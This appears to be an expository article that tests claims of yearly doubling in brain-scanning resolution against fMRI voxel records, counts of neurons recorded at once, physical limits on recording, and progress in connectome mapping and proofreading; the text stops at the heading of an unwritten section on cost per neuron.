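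Smaller voxels remove some of the blur from veins. Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, scanned the visual cortex of four people at 10.5 tesla with 0.35-millimetre voxels. They estimate that each voxel contained fewer than 2,000 neurons. While the volunteers watched flickering checkerboards, activity peaked in the middle of the cortex, in the layer that receives input from the eyes. A visible stripe of nerve fibres marks this layer, so the researchers could check that the peak was in the right place. The peak disappeared when they rescanned one of the four with a more common set-up, 0.8-millimetre voxels at 7 tesla.

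This is an impressive result, and animal experiments had predicted where the peak should be. But the signal was still biased towards the surface. Voxels of 0.35 millimetres suppress only the effect of the largest surface veins. Knudsen and colleagues expect that reducing the effect of the veins running up through the cortex would require voxels smaller than about 0.1 millimetres, which is more than 40 times smaller by volume. Image distortion and movement were also harder to correct at 0.35 millimetres, and two runs in which one volunteer moved more than 2 millimetres were probably unusable.

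### The record so far

Two groups introduced fMRI in 1992, and one of them worked at 4 tesla when hospital scanners had 1.5 or less, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026). Researchers obtained the first human images at 8 tesla in 1998. *Germany's journey toward 14 Tesla human magnetic resonance* (2023) reports that the University of Minnesota installed its 10.5-tesla magnet in 2013 but did not get permission to scan living people until 2017. The French Atomic Energy Commission launched the 11.7-tesla Iseult project in 2001. Its 132-ton magnet first reached full strength in July 2019, according to *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI*, and researchers scanned the first volunteers in 2023. Groups in the Netherlands and Germany are planning 14-tesla machines.

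The doubling time for the highest magnetic field used on people is about 20 years if we count from 4 tesla in 1992, but about 45 years if we count from 8 tesla in 1998.

Voxels have shrunk faster than that, thanks to better coils, faster gradients, motion correction and software that removes noise. In anatomical scans, Federau and Gallichan (2016) reached 0.35 millimetres with about two hours of scanning, in *Motion-Correction Enabled Ultra-High Resolution In-Vivo 7T-MRI of the Brain*. Lüsebrink and colleagues reached 0.25 millimetres the following year, and Chu and colleagues have since scanned a whole living brain at 0.2 millimetres in 25 minutes. For fMRI, the NexGen 7T scanner reached 0.35 millimetres in part of the brain and 0.56 millimetres across the whole brain. Deep structures are harder to image because they lie far from the receiver coils. Even so, Lazarova, Knudsen and colleagues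 (2026) mapped activity in the hippocampus at 0.5 millimetres in *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T*, compared with a previous best of about 0.8 millimetres.

| Published | Kind of scan | Voxel | Volume in mm³ | Field | Coverage and time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Anatomy | 0.35 mm | 0.043 | 7 T | 124 minutes | Federau and Gallichan |
| 2017 | Anatomy | 0.25 mm | 0.016 | 7 T | whole brain, 8 hours | Lüsebrink and colleagues |
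| 2024 | Anatomy | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 mm | 0.036 | 11.7 T | separate slices, 5 minutes | Boulant and colleagues |
| 2026 | Anatomy | 0.2 mm | 0.008 | 11.7 T | whole brain, 25 minutes | Chu and colleagues |
| 2023 | fMRI | 0.56 mm | 0.18 | 7 T | whole brain | Feinberg and colleagues |
| 2023 | fMRI | 0.35 mm | 0.043 | 7 T | part of the brain | Feinberg and colleagues |
| 2026 | fMRI | 0.35 mm | 0.043 | 10.5 T | slab 14 mm thick, 5 seconds per image | Knudsen and colleagues |
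| 2026 | fMRI | 0.5 mm | 0.125 | 10.5 T | slab around the hippocampus, 5 seconds per image | Lazarova and colleagues |
| 2026 | fMRI | 1.2 mm | 1.7 | 11.7 T | whole brain, 2 seconds per image | Obriot and colleagues |

Published resolution figures can overstate how much detail a scan shows. The 2024 scans look sharper than those of 2017, but each voxel is a millimetre deep and has the volume of a cube about 0.33 millimetres across. *Resolving laminar activation in human V1 using ultra-high spatial resolution fMRI* (Kashyap, Ivanov and colleagues, 2018) reported an fMRI resolution of 0.1 millimetres, but only in one direction. True resolution may also be coarser than the voxel size. In the 0.25-millimetre scans, the way the computer filled in unmeasured data blurred one direction to about 0.29 millimetres.

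Boulant and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They scanned for 4 minutes and 17 seconds at each of 3, 7 and 11.7 tesla, and adjusted the voxel size until the images had similar contrast relative to noise. With slices 1 millimetre thick, the voxels were 0.5, 0.325 and 0.2 millimetres wide. From 7 to 11.7 tesla, voxel volume shrank 2.6-fold, close to the 2.7-fold gain in signal-to-noise that Chu and colleagues later measured. So the formula works well in practice, and there is no sign that a stronger magnet brings a benefit that the formula leaves out.

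The strongest MRI magnet has not yet produced the smallest fMRI voxels. The first attempts at 11.7 tesla, on two volunteers, failed to show even the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together when a person rests. Obriot and colleagues redesigned the gradient pulses to reduce vibrations and improved the motion correction, and could then detect the network. At 1.2 millimetres, their signal was about as steady as at 7 tesla, because the main noise at that size comes from the body, such as from breathing and pulse, and grows with the signal. At 0.8 millimetres, the signal was roughly two to three times steadier at 11.7 tesla than at 7 tesla, though they compared only two people at each field strength.

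### Testing the yearly doubling

In 2005 Kurzweil gave the resolution of fMRI as 1 to 3 millimetres. In 2023 the NexGen 7T scanner was routinely producing fMRI with voxels about 0.4 millimetres across. Starting from 1 millimetre, that is a 16-fold reduction in voxel volume, or four doublings of resolution by volume in 18 years. Starting from 3 millimetres, it is a 420-fold reduction, or almost nine doublings. The doubling time is therefore between 2.1 and 4.5 years. If resolution by volume had doubled every year from 1 millimetre, voxels would have been about 16 micrometres across in 2023, with a volume about 17,000 times smaller than that of the actual ones.

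The range is wide because Kurzweil's two figures describe different kinds of scan. In 2005, 3 millimetres was ordinary and 1 millimetre was sharp. The 2.1-year figure therefore compares an ordinary scan at the start with a record at the end, which makes progress look faster than it does when scans of the same kind are compared.

| Comparison | From | To | Doubling time by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
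| Ordinary fMRI in 2005, best in 2023 | 3 mm | 0.4 mm, part of the brain | 2.1 years |
| Sharp fMRI in 2005, best in 2023 | 1 mm | 0.4 mm, part of the brain | 4.5 years |
| Sharp fMRI in 2005, best whole-brain fMRI in 2023 | 1 mm | 0.56 mm | 7 years |
| Ordinary fMRI in 2005 and in 2023 | 3 mm | 2 to 3 mm | 10 years at best |
| Best whole-brain anatomy in 2017 and in 2026 | 0.25 mm | 0.2 mm | more than 9 years |

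The 2023 figure for ordinary fMRI, 2 to 3 millimetres on standard 3-tesla machines, comes from NR Times' *Brain imaging breakthrough accelerates MRI capabilities* (2023). Feinberg and colleagues put the typical voxel at about 3 millimetres, in which case voxels hadn't shrunk at all. Anatomical scans are similar. *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI* (2026) still describes 1 millimetre as the most typical resolution in the literature, and 0.5 millimetres as the finest a whole-brain scan can reach within about 15 minutes.

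Record resolutions spread slowly because the machines that achieve them are rare and expensive. *Ultra-High Contrast MRI* (2024) estimates that about 120 of the world's 60,000 MRI scanners have a field of 7 tesla or more, and that the 11.7-tesla system cost roughly $75 million. The NexGen project received over $22 million. The records show what MRI can do, but most brain data will come from ordinary scanners for a long time.

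The last row of the table slightly understates recent progress, since the 2026 scan took 25 minutes instead of eight hours. Converting the saved time into signal-to-noise gives a gain of about three doublings in nine years, or one every three years. This figure is rough because the two scans used different types of contrast, but it is still far below one doubling a year.

fMRI does better when measured against Kurzweil's looser claim about "overall" resolution in space and time. The Transmitter's *Functional MRI can do more than you think* reports that an image of the whole brain used to take about 3 seconds and can now take less than 300 milliseconds. Multiplying this tenfold gain by the improvement in whole-brain voxels since 2005 gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years from a 3-millimetre start, or a little over 3 years from 1 millimetre. Even these doubling times are too short, because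 they combine the best speed with the best sharpness, and a scanner has to trade one against the other. Faster images can show activity in one region starting a few hundred milliseconds before another, but they sample the slow blood response more often without making it any quicker.

### Scans of dead brains

Much finer MRI images exist, but they show dead tissue, which doesn't move and can stay in the scanner for days. *7 Tesla MRI of the ex vivo human brain* (2019) describes a whole human brain imaged at 0.1 millimetres in 100 hours. Its voxels have an eighth of the volume of those in the best scan of a living brain. This is close to the formula's prediction that 240 times the scan time, at a weaker field, should allow voxels with about a sixth of the volume.

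Smaller brains allow smaller voxels, partly because the receiver coil can fit tightly around them. In *Ex Vivo Mouse Brain Microscopy at 15T with Loop-Gap RF Coil*, Cohen and Ackerman (2018) imaged a dead mouse brain at about 20 micrometres in 27 hours, which they believed was a record for a whole mouse brain. Adding results like these to a chart of human scanners would make the trend look much steeper, but they don't bring us closer to imaging a living human brain at that scale. Even 20 micrometres is about a thousand times too coarse to trace the brain's wiring.

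### EEG, MEG and ultrasound

Other scanners outside the head avoid some of MRI's problems but have worse ones. EEG has excellent timing, but the skull and scalp spread the voltages out before they reach the electrodes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents. These fields pass through the skull with little distortion, but they are extremely weak, and they fade and blend together with distance. With both methods, many different patterns of current inside the head produce exactly the same readings outside it. More sensors help locate a strong source but can't recover millions of separate ones, so researchers have to make assumptions about where the activity is likely to be.

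Ultrasound can resolve about 0.1 millimetres in exposed brain tissue, using frequencies of around 15 megahertz, but an adult skull absorbs and distorts sound at that frequency. Frequencies below about 1 megahertz get through much better, but their wavelength is 1.5 millimetres or more, so the image is coarse. Surgeons can remove a piece of skull or replace it with a material that lets the sound through, but that makes the method invasive. Like fMRI, functional ultrasound measures blood flow, so it tracks the activity of neurons slowly and indirectly.

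## How many neurons can be recorded at once

Researchers use electrodes or microscopes to follow individual neurons in a living brain, and they usually measure progress by how many neurons they can record at once. That number has grown exponentially since the 1950s. Estimates of its doubling time range from about two to 7.4 years, depending on the recording method and how the analyst fits the curve. All are longer than the one year that Kurzweil claimed for brain scanning.

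### How electrodes pick out a neuron

When a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it changes by between 0.1 and 1 millivolt. This signal drops to a little over a third of its strength with every 28 micrometres of distance, while the background noise is at least 10 to 20 microvolts everywhere. In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Adam Marblestone and colleagues used these figures to work out the greatest distance r at which an electrode can detect a spike:

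r = 28 micrometres × ln(S)

where S is the strength of the signal right beside the neuron, divided by the noise. With the equipment of 2013, S was at most about 100, which gives a range of about 130 micrometres. Because the range depends on the logarithm of S, an electrode with a tenth of the noise would reach only about 190 micrometres. Better electrodes therefore can't replace more electrodes.

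In mouse cortex, about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode, and their signals overlap. Researchers separate the signals by spike sorting, in which software uses each spike's shape to assign it to a neuron. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that even ideal software could separate only about 100 neurons per electrode, because a single noisy voltage trace can't carry enough information to show which of 800 cells fired and when. In practice, *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies typically separate no more than about three neurons per electrode.

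Placing electrodes close together makes it easier to sort spikes by neuron, because several electrodes then detect the same spike at different strengths. The best-known dense probe is Neuropixels, a silicon needle 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick. According to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*, more than a dozen of its recording sites often detect the same neuron. The original probe has 960 sites, but researchers can read only 384 at once (Chen and Pesaran, 2021, *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience*). One probe can record hundreds of neurons with millisecond timing, all of them close to its path into the brain.

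### How microscopes film neurons

Calcium imaging is slow partly because the calcium level inside a neuron can rise within a millisecond but takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall again. The glow from one spike therefore runs into the next. The indicator proteins available in 2013 could distinguish individual spikes only in neurons firing fewer than about 50 to 100 times a second.

The microscope also adds a delay. In a mouse, it usually scans a laser beam across the tissue, so the more neurons it films, the less often it returns to each one. Chen and Pesaran describe this as a trade-off between speed, field of view and depth. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in a 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetre piece of mouse cortex, at about two images a second. A neuron may fire many times between images. But researchers can see where each cell is, label particular types of cell, and record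 the same cells again weeks later.

Voltage imaging might eventually combine the advantages of both methods. Its indicators respond to the neuron's voltage itself, so it can show single spikes. But a spike is so brief that it leaves very little time to collect light, so the indicators have to be bright. Zanichelli and colleagues report that voltage imaging has gone from recording hundreds of neurons in 2008 to tens of thousands, in larval zebrafish, though the recordings are still short.

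### A doubling every seven years

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording measured the long-term growth in the number of neurons recorded at once in a 2011 paper, *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*. They collected 56 studies from about five decades, starting with the single electrodes of the 1950s, according to Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. The largest number of neurons recorded at once grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4.

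Stevenson and Kording predicted that if the trend continued, physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, or by 2026. The forecast was cautious because 15 years is only about two doublings, a fourfold increase from the about 250 neurons that electrodes could record in the early 2010s.

The forecast came true early. By 2017 researchers had recorded more than 700 neurons with two Neuropixels probes, according to Neuroscience News' *New Silicon Probe Records Activity of Hundreds of Neurons Simultaneously*. Kaszás and colleagues report that a 2022 study recorded up to 1,355 neurons in mouse cortex with 1,024 flexible electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best electrode recordings of 2025 at several thousand neurons.

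Some large numbers in the literature don't belong on this curve. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a 45-millimetre Neuropixels probe for macaques that recorded 3,029 neurons in one session by switching between five sections of the probe. The largest simultaneous recording it describes from one section had 446 neurons. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once, but the electrodes were touching a mouse retina outside the body, and several picked up each neuron. Recordings from people are much smaller. Those that Kaszás and colleagues list range from 32 to 202 neurons.

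Stevenson and Kording also used data from motor and visual cortex to test whether recording more neurons helps predict when a given neuron will spike. The traditional method relates each neuron separately to a stimulus or movement, so recording more neurons doesn't improve its predictions. When models also included the activity of the other recorded neurons, predictions did improve, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of neurons. Going from 100 neurons to 1,000 therefore helped about as much as going from 10 to 100.

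Because the number of neurons recorded at once doubles about every seven years, this rule means predictive accuracy grows only linearly, with the same small gain from each doubling. The rule comes from recordings that missed nearly all of a neuron's inputs, and Stevenson and Kording expected accuracy to level off once researchers could record most of them. Even so, anyone who hopes to fit a brain model to such data can't expect a thousand times more neurons to make the predictions a thousand times better.

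### Why other fits give shorter doubling times

Stevenson has kept adding to the data in his lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which collects electrode recordings made since about 1950. Its text still gives a doubling time of about seven years, but his updated estimate is six. Urai, Doiron and colleagues published an expanded set of recordings in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) and concluded that growth over the previous decade had exceeded the 2011 prediction. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault then refitted their data on the blog xcorr and got much shorter doubling times.

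Mineault's first model for electrodes, a Poisson regression, gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. Stevenson and Kording had used the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, which gives a study 50% above the line the same weight whether it dates from 1960 or 2020. Under a Poisson model, the typical error is instead the square root of the expected count. That is 2 neurons, or 50%, for an expected count of 4, but only about 32 neurons, or 3%, for an expected count of 1,000. The fitted curve therefore has to pass close to the large recent recordings and can miss the small early ones. Because growth has been faster in recent years, the Poisson curve is steeper.

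The second model was a double exponential, in which the growth rate rises over time. It fitted the points better and gave a doubling time of 3.6 years at the end of the curve, where growth is fastest. The 7.4 years is an average over several decades, so the two figures don't conflict. Mineault's model, which includes no physical ceiling, projected electrode recordings of a million neurons by 2045.

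The stated range of 3.5 to 3.7 years for the 3.6-year doubling time is surely too narrow. Laboratories use different equipment for different purposes, so neuron counts from the same year vary by far more than the square root of their average, which is the spread a Poisson model assumes. For this reason, Mineault had to switch to a model that allows more scatter for the imaging data, and he set the amount by hand because the calculation wouldn't converge otherwise. That model gave a doubling time of a little under two years. After seeing these results, Stevenson reanalysed the electrode data and got a doubling time of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

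| Estimate | Method of recording | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | Electrodes | 7.4 years | 2.6-fold |
| Stevenson, updated data | Electrodes | 6 years | 3.2-fold |
| Stevenson, reanalysis | Electrodes | 4.5–5.6 years | 3.4- to 4.7-fold |
| Mineault, Poisson | Electrodes | 4.5 years | 4.7-fold |
| Mineault, double exponential | Electrodes | 3.6 years | 6.9-fold |
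| Mineault, imaging | Calcium imaging | just under 2 years | more than 32-fold |

For electrodes, about five years seems the most reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an increase from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025, and if that is roughly tenfold, the doubling time is 5.1 years. Whether progress is still accelerating is less clear. Urai and colleagues credit much of the recent growth to Neuropixels, and a single successful invention can speed up growth for a while without changing the long-term rate.

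The two-year doubling time for imaging already looks out of date. Researchers reported recording a million mouse neurons in 2021, and that was still the record in 2025. If the record had doubled every two years, it would have reached about four million by then.

Small differences in the growth rate become large over long periods. Urai and colleagues estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse brain could take anywhere from two decades to more than a century. Kording thought the seven-year pace was too slow. "We'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain," he told Caltech for an article about a US military research programme that aimed to record a million neurons within four years, using a small wireless implant. Researchers have since recorded a million neurons in mice with microscopes, but electrode recordings in 2025 still captured less than a hundredth of that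 number.

### How much of a brain the best recordings cover

No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with single-neuron resolution, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The closest anyone has come is with the larval zebrafish, which is so small and transparent that a microscope can image nearly its whole brain. In 2013, researchers recorded about 80% of its roughly 100,000 neurons, taking 1.25 seconds for each image of the brain. As of 2025, 80% was still the best coverage.

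*From calcium imaging to graph topology* states that researchers can record all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the proportion at about half. A million neurons is about a tenth of those in a mouse's cortex but only around 1% of those in its whole brain.

Counting neurons alone favours slow methods, so Zanichelli and colleagues also calculate an information rate. They multiply the number of neurons by how many times a second the method can usefully measure each one, capped at 200. The cap keeps electrodes, which can take thousands of measurements a second, from dominating the comparison. By this measure, the best recordings have improved about 100-fold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years.

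Applying the formula to some of the recordings above shows how much imaging gives up in speed.

| Recording | Neurons | Measurements per neuron per second | Information rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging, 2013 | 80,000 | 0.8 | 64,000 |
| Mouse cortex, electrodes, 2022 | 1,355 | 200 (capped) | 271,000 |
| Mouse cortex, calcium imaging, 2021 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Whole mouse brain, theoretical maximum | 75,000,000 | 200 | 15,000,000,000 |

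The million-neuron film has over 700 times as many neurons as the electrode recording, but its information rate is only about seven times as high. The maximum rate for a mouse is 7,500 times that of the film. This measure is rough because it leaves out how long a recording lasts and counts a blurred calcium signal the same as a precise voltage reading.

### Limits from light, heat and bandwidth

Visible light travels only about 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it scatters, so ordinary microscopes can't resolve individual neurons more than a few hundred micrometres down. Two-photon microscopy uses infrared light, which gets further. Two infrared photons have to strike an indicator molecule at almost the same time to make it glow, which happens only where the laser is focused. The glow can therefore be traced to that spot, however much it scatters on the way out. This extends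 the range to a millimetre or slightly more, but most of a mouse brain is deeper than that.

The next problem is heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a mouse brain warms by 2°C, about the most it can tolerate for hours, if a recording method adds some 40 milliwatts. Two-photon microscopy needs at least one laser pulse of about 0.1 nanojoules for each neuron in each image. Filming 100 million neurons, a round figure for the mouse brain, 1,000 times a second would therefore take

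10⁸ × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

which is 250 times the limit. At two images a second, the same sum gives only 20 milliwatts. Heat is thus a good reason to expect that films of very many neurons will stay slow, unless chemists find indicators that need much weaker pulses. Some nanocrystals called quantum dots absorb infrared light so well that they could bring the total down to around 100 milliwatts.

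Scanning speed is also a limit, though engineers have more room to improve it. In 2013, the fastest scanners took about 0.1 microseconds to move between points, or ten seconds to cover 100 million neurons. Recording 1,000 images a second would require scanning 10,000 times faster. Several beams can scan in parallel to increase speed. *Multiregion neuronal activity* suggests that a row of identical microscopes, each covering a million neurons, might record most of the mouse cortex, though still at low speed.

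Bandwidth is a fairly small obstacle if a cable leads out of the brain. Using one bit per neuron per millisecond to record whether it fired, a mouse brain would produce about 100 gigabits a second, which optical fibre can easily carry. The data would also compress well, because most neurons are silent most of the time. For a neuron that fires five times a second, compression could reduce the data from 1,000 bits a second to about 45.

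Kurzweil's plan for scanning the brain from inside depended on wireless devices. Marblestone and colleagues found that sending the activity of a whole brain by radio would use too much power, though infrared light or ultrasound might work. The electronics inside the implants would also have to be 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than those of 2013 to avoid overheating the tissue. The capillaries that Kurzweil hoped to use are about 8 micrometres wide on average and as narrow as 3 or 4, and blocking many of them could cause a stroke.

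### Limits from damaged tissue

Electrodes avoid the scattering problem, but they take up space. Marblestone and colleagues assumed, as a first guess, that a brain could tolerate losing 1% of its volume to wires. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take 750,000 electrodes if software could separate 100 neurons on each, and 7.5 million if it could separate only 10. With 7.5 million electrodes, each wire could be at most about 0.4 micrometres thick. Chip makers can produce structures that fine, so they concluded that volume alone was unlikely to rule out whole-brain recording.

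Kleinfeld and colleagues similarly argued in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* (2019) that engineers should be able to make rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex. They considered the strength and electrical properties of existing materials, noise, the space between cells and heat from the electronics.

Kaszás and colleagues accept the volume limit but doubt that anyone could get such electrodes into a brain. In their example, a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 92,000 neurons, so recording them all at three neurons per electrode would take nearly 31,000 electrodes. If each had its own shaft, the shafts could be no more than 0.6 micrometres thick, but a shaft thinner than about 5 micrometres buckles when pushed into the cortex. Stiffness depends on the fourth power of thickness, so a 0.6-micrometre shaft would have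 about one five-thousandth of the stiffness of a 5-micrometre one. With 50 electrodes on each shaft, 608 shafts would be enough and each could be up to 4.6 micrometres thick, which is still slightly too thin to go in unsupported.

Surgeons can insert a softer probe by attaching it to a stiff wire, which they then withdraw, but the wire does most of the damage. Kaszás and colleagues measure the damage with what they call the butcher number, the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. It should be below 0.05 for a method that aims to record nearly every neuron. It ranges from about 4 to 300 for conventional rigid probes and exceeds 1,000 for some flexible meshes injected through a needle.

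The most promising result found was a 2022 experiment in which 1,024 flexible electrodes recorded 987 neurons within a cubic millimetre. Inserting the electrodes destroyed at least 4% of the tissue, and the butcher number was about two. The recording captured only about 1% of the neurons there, or 5 to 10% of the active ones if as many as 90% were silent. Recording the rest in the same way would require several times as many shafts and destroy a large part of the tissue under study.

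The brain also reacts to probes left inside it. Most neurons within up to 100 micrometres of a large rigid probe may die. Thin fibres do much less harm, and 32 shafts placed 400 micrometres apart caused no more inflammation than opening the skull and the membrane beneath it. But a complete recording would need shafts much closer together. When 16 carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, were placed 80 micrometres apart, they caused a measurable reaction and stretched the neurons around their tips. Kaszás and colleagues therefore think it highly unlikely that thousands of rigid shafts could record most of the neurons in a piece of cortex. Nobody has tested this at full scale, but their argument is based on results from living animals, whereas Kleinfeld and colleagues argued about what engineers could build.

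Zanichelli and colleagues likewise expect that recording whole mammalian brains will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They think mapping the wiring is more promising, because dead tissue can't overheat or scar and microscopists can take as long as they need to image it.

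## How brain tissue is sliced, imaged and traced into a wiring diagram

Microscopes could resolve synapses long before anyone mapped a nervous system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopes could distinguish details smaller than 10 nanometres in the 1930s and reached 2 nanometres in 1944, which is finer than a wiring diagram requires. The changes since then have been in how much tissue laboratories can image and trace, and in the cost per neuron.

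### From a brain to a stack of images

Technicians first pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels as the animal dies, so that the tissue keeps its structure. They then remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out in an electron microscope. Large blocks of tissue used to take up the stain unevenly, but *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that newer methods can stain a whole mouse brain consistently.

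Microscopists can then cut the block into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each slice, or they can image the exposed face of the block, shave off a thin layer and repeat. A beam of ions can remove layers of only 5 to 20 nanometres, so the image is as sharp in depth as it is across, which makes thin fibres easier to follow. But the method is slow. Berg, Beckett and colleagues used it to image the nervous system of a male fruit fly (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025). Seven microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres, or about 0.0009 cubic millimetres per machine per month.

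Slicing is faster because the images can be coarser in depth and several microscopes can image different slices at the same time. Some microscopes also split their electron beam into 61 or 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. A 91-beam machine can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but maintenance and sample changes lower the average to between 100 and 200 million.

Cutting the slices can hold up the work. One automated system, GridTape, collects more than 4,000 slices a day, each about 1 square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick. Collins and colleagues calculate that a single machine working at that rate would need over eight years to slice a mouse brain. Wider knives would shorten this. Slices can also fold, warp, shrink or go missing. If several in a row are missing, a thin axon may shift sideways across the gap, and it may be unclear which of many similar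 outlines in the next good image belongs to it.

Software must then align each image with its neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe misalignment as a dominant cause of later tracing errors, though the best methods now leave as few as 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. At that rate, with images 20 nanometres apart, a millimetre of axon running straight through the stack would cross 50,000 images and about 30 misaligned pairs.

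### Why one tracing error matters

Once the images line up, other software traces the outline of each neuron through the stack, a step called segmentation. One widely used program, the flood-filling network, starts from a single pixel and identifies which other pixels belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*).

*ConnectomeBench* (2025) distinguishes split errors, which break one neuron into separate pieces, from merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons. A single mistake of either kind in one image can put thousands of synapses in the wrong place. If a split occurs near the base of a long branch, the neuron loses every synapse beyond the split. A merge gives a neuron connections that belong to another cell, so a model built from the map would send signals along a path that doesn't exist.

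The risk rises steeply with the length of the axon. If the software has a probability p of making an error at each image, and errors are independent, the chance of following an axon correctly through n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Even software that makes only one mistake in every 50,000 images would trace just 37% of 1-millimetre axons without an error, and about one in 22,000 of those 10 millimetres long. With a tenth of that error rate, it would trace 90% of the short axons and 37% of the long ones correctly. Software that works well on a fly may therefore fail on a mouse, whose neurons are much larger.

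Human proofreaders correct the remaining errors. They inspect a neuron in three dimensions alongside the original images, attach missing pieces and cut off pieces that don't belong. They don't check every fragment. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps a female fly, proofreaders started from the nucleus of each cell and extended the neuron outwards. For sensory neurons, whose cell bodies usually lie outside the brain and nerve cord, they started from cross-sections of the nerves. They also checked loose fragments that had more than 100 outgoing connections.

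Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading the male fly's wiring diagram took 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes for each of its 166,691 neurons. Manual tracing in one early fly project took about 11 hours per neuron, so automation has made fly neurons roughly 20 times quicker to reconstruct. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives a similar figure of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

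A finished map still has errors and gaps. In the male fly, software found 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal. About 18% of the synapses it detected were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Proofreaders connected 94% of the sending sites to a neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sites. Only 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million, have both ends on proofread neurons. Many of the others end on small fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron.

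Berg and colleagues are confident that they have essentially every traceable neuron, and their completion rates are similar to or better than those of earlier maps. The map is good enough to show which types of neuron connect strongly to which others, but an emulation that needed every synapse would lack more than half of them. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program, trained on the proofreaders' decisions, that attached 200,000 more fragments to neurons in this map.

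### Finished and unfinished maps

The first complete wiring diagram, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. The biologist John White and his colleagues traced about 300 neurons by hand and combined images from several worms. It took almost 40 more years to map a whole adult fly brain.

| Published | Animal | Neurons | Extent | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm | about 300 | whole nervous system | finished, a composite of several worms |
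| 2020 | Female fly | 25,000 | about half the brain | proofread |
| 2022 | Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain | imaged; a fully proofread map was still to come in September 2026 |
| 2024 | Female fly | 139,255 | whole brain, 0.02–0.08 mm³ | proofread |
| 2024 | Human | about 16,000 | 1.05 mm³ of cortex | 104 neurons proofread at release |
| 2025 | Mouse | about 120,000 | about 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 1,700 neurons proofread |
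| 2026 | Male fly | 166,691 | brain and nerve cord, 0.082 mm³ | proofread |

The count for the 2024 fly comes from FlyWire, the project that proofread its wiring diagram. The volume of the fly's brain is uncertain because published figures disagree. Collins and colleagues give 0.0175 cubic millimetres, while E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing new mapping methods, says a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's, which implies a fly brain of nearly 0.08 cubic millimetres.

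Berg and colleagues released the male fly map as a preprint in October 2025, and the journal *Cell* published it in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain call the map the largest of any brain so far by number of neurons. The mouse sample is 12 times larger by volume, but proofreaders had finished less than 2% of its neurons by 2025. Laboratories can now image far more mammalian brain tissue than they can afford to trace.

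By September 2024, proofreaders had made 1,046,656 corrections in the mouse sample but had left most neurons unfinished. They had concentrated on the cells that particular studies needed and on the errors that most affected the wiring. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports more than 200,000 cells, including cells other than neurons. *ConnectomeBench* misleadingly describes these as about 200,000 proofread neurons.

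The human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is a slab 0.17 millimetres thick. Shapson-Coe et al. (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, describe its reconstruction. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. With a brain volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres, the calculation is

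1.05 mm³ / 1,200,000 mm³ = 0.0000009, or about 0.00009%

which is roughly one part in 1.1 million. The first figure is about right for a large brain, and the second is about 90 times too small.

Over 40 years, the largest finished map has grown from about 300 neurons to the male fly's 166,691, doubling every 4.4 years on average. The doubling time is 2.2 years if measured only from the 2020 map of half a fly's brain. Neither figure is very informative, because researchers map whole animals and have few to choose from. A finished map of a zebrafish larva would not set a record, because the larva has fewer neurons than a fly. The next major target, a mouse, has about 70 million neurons, 420 times as many as the male fly.

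### The cost of a neuron

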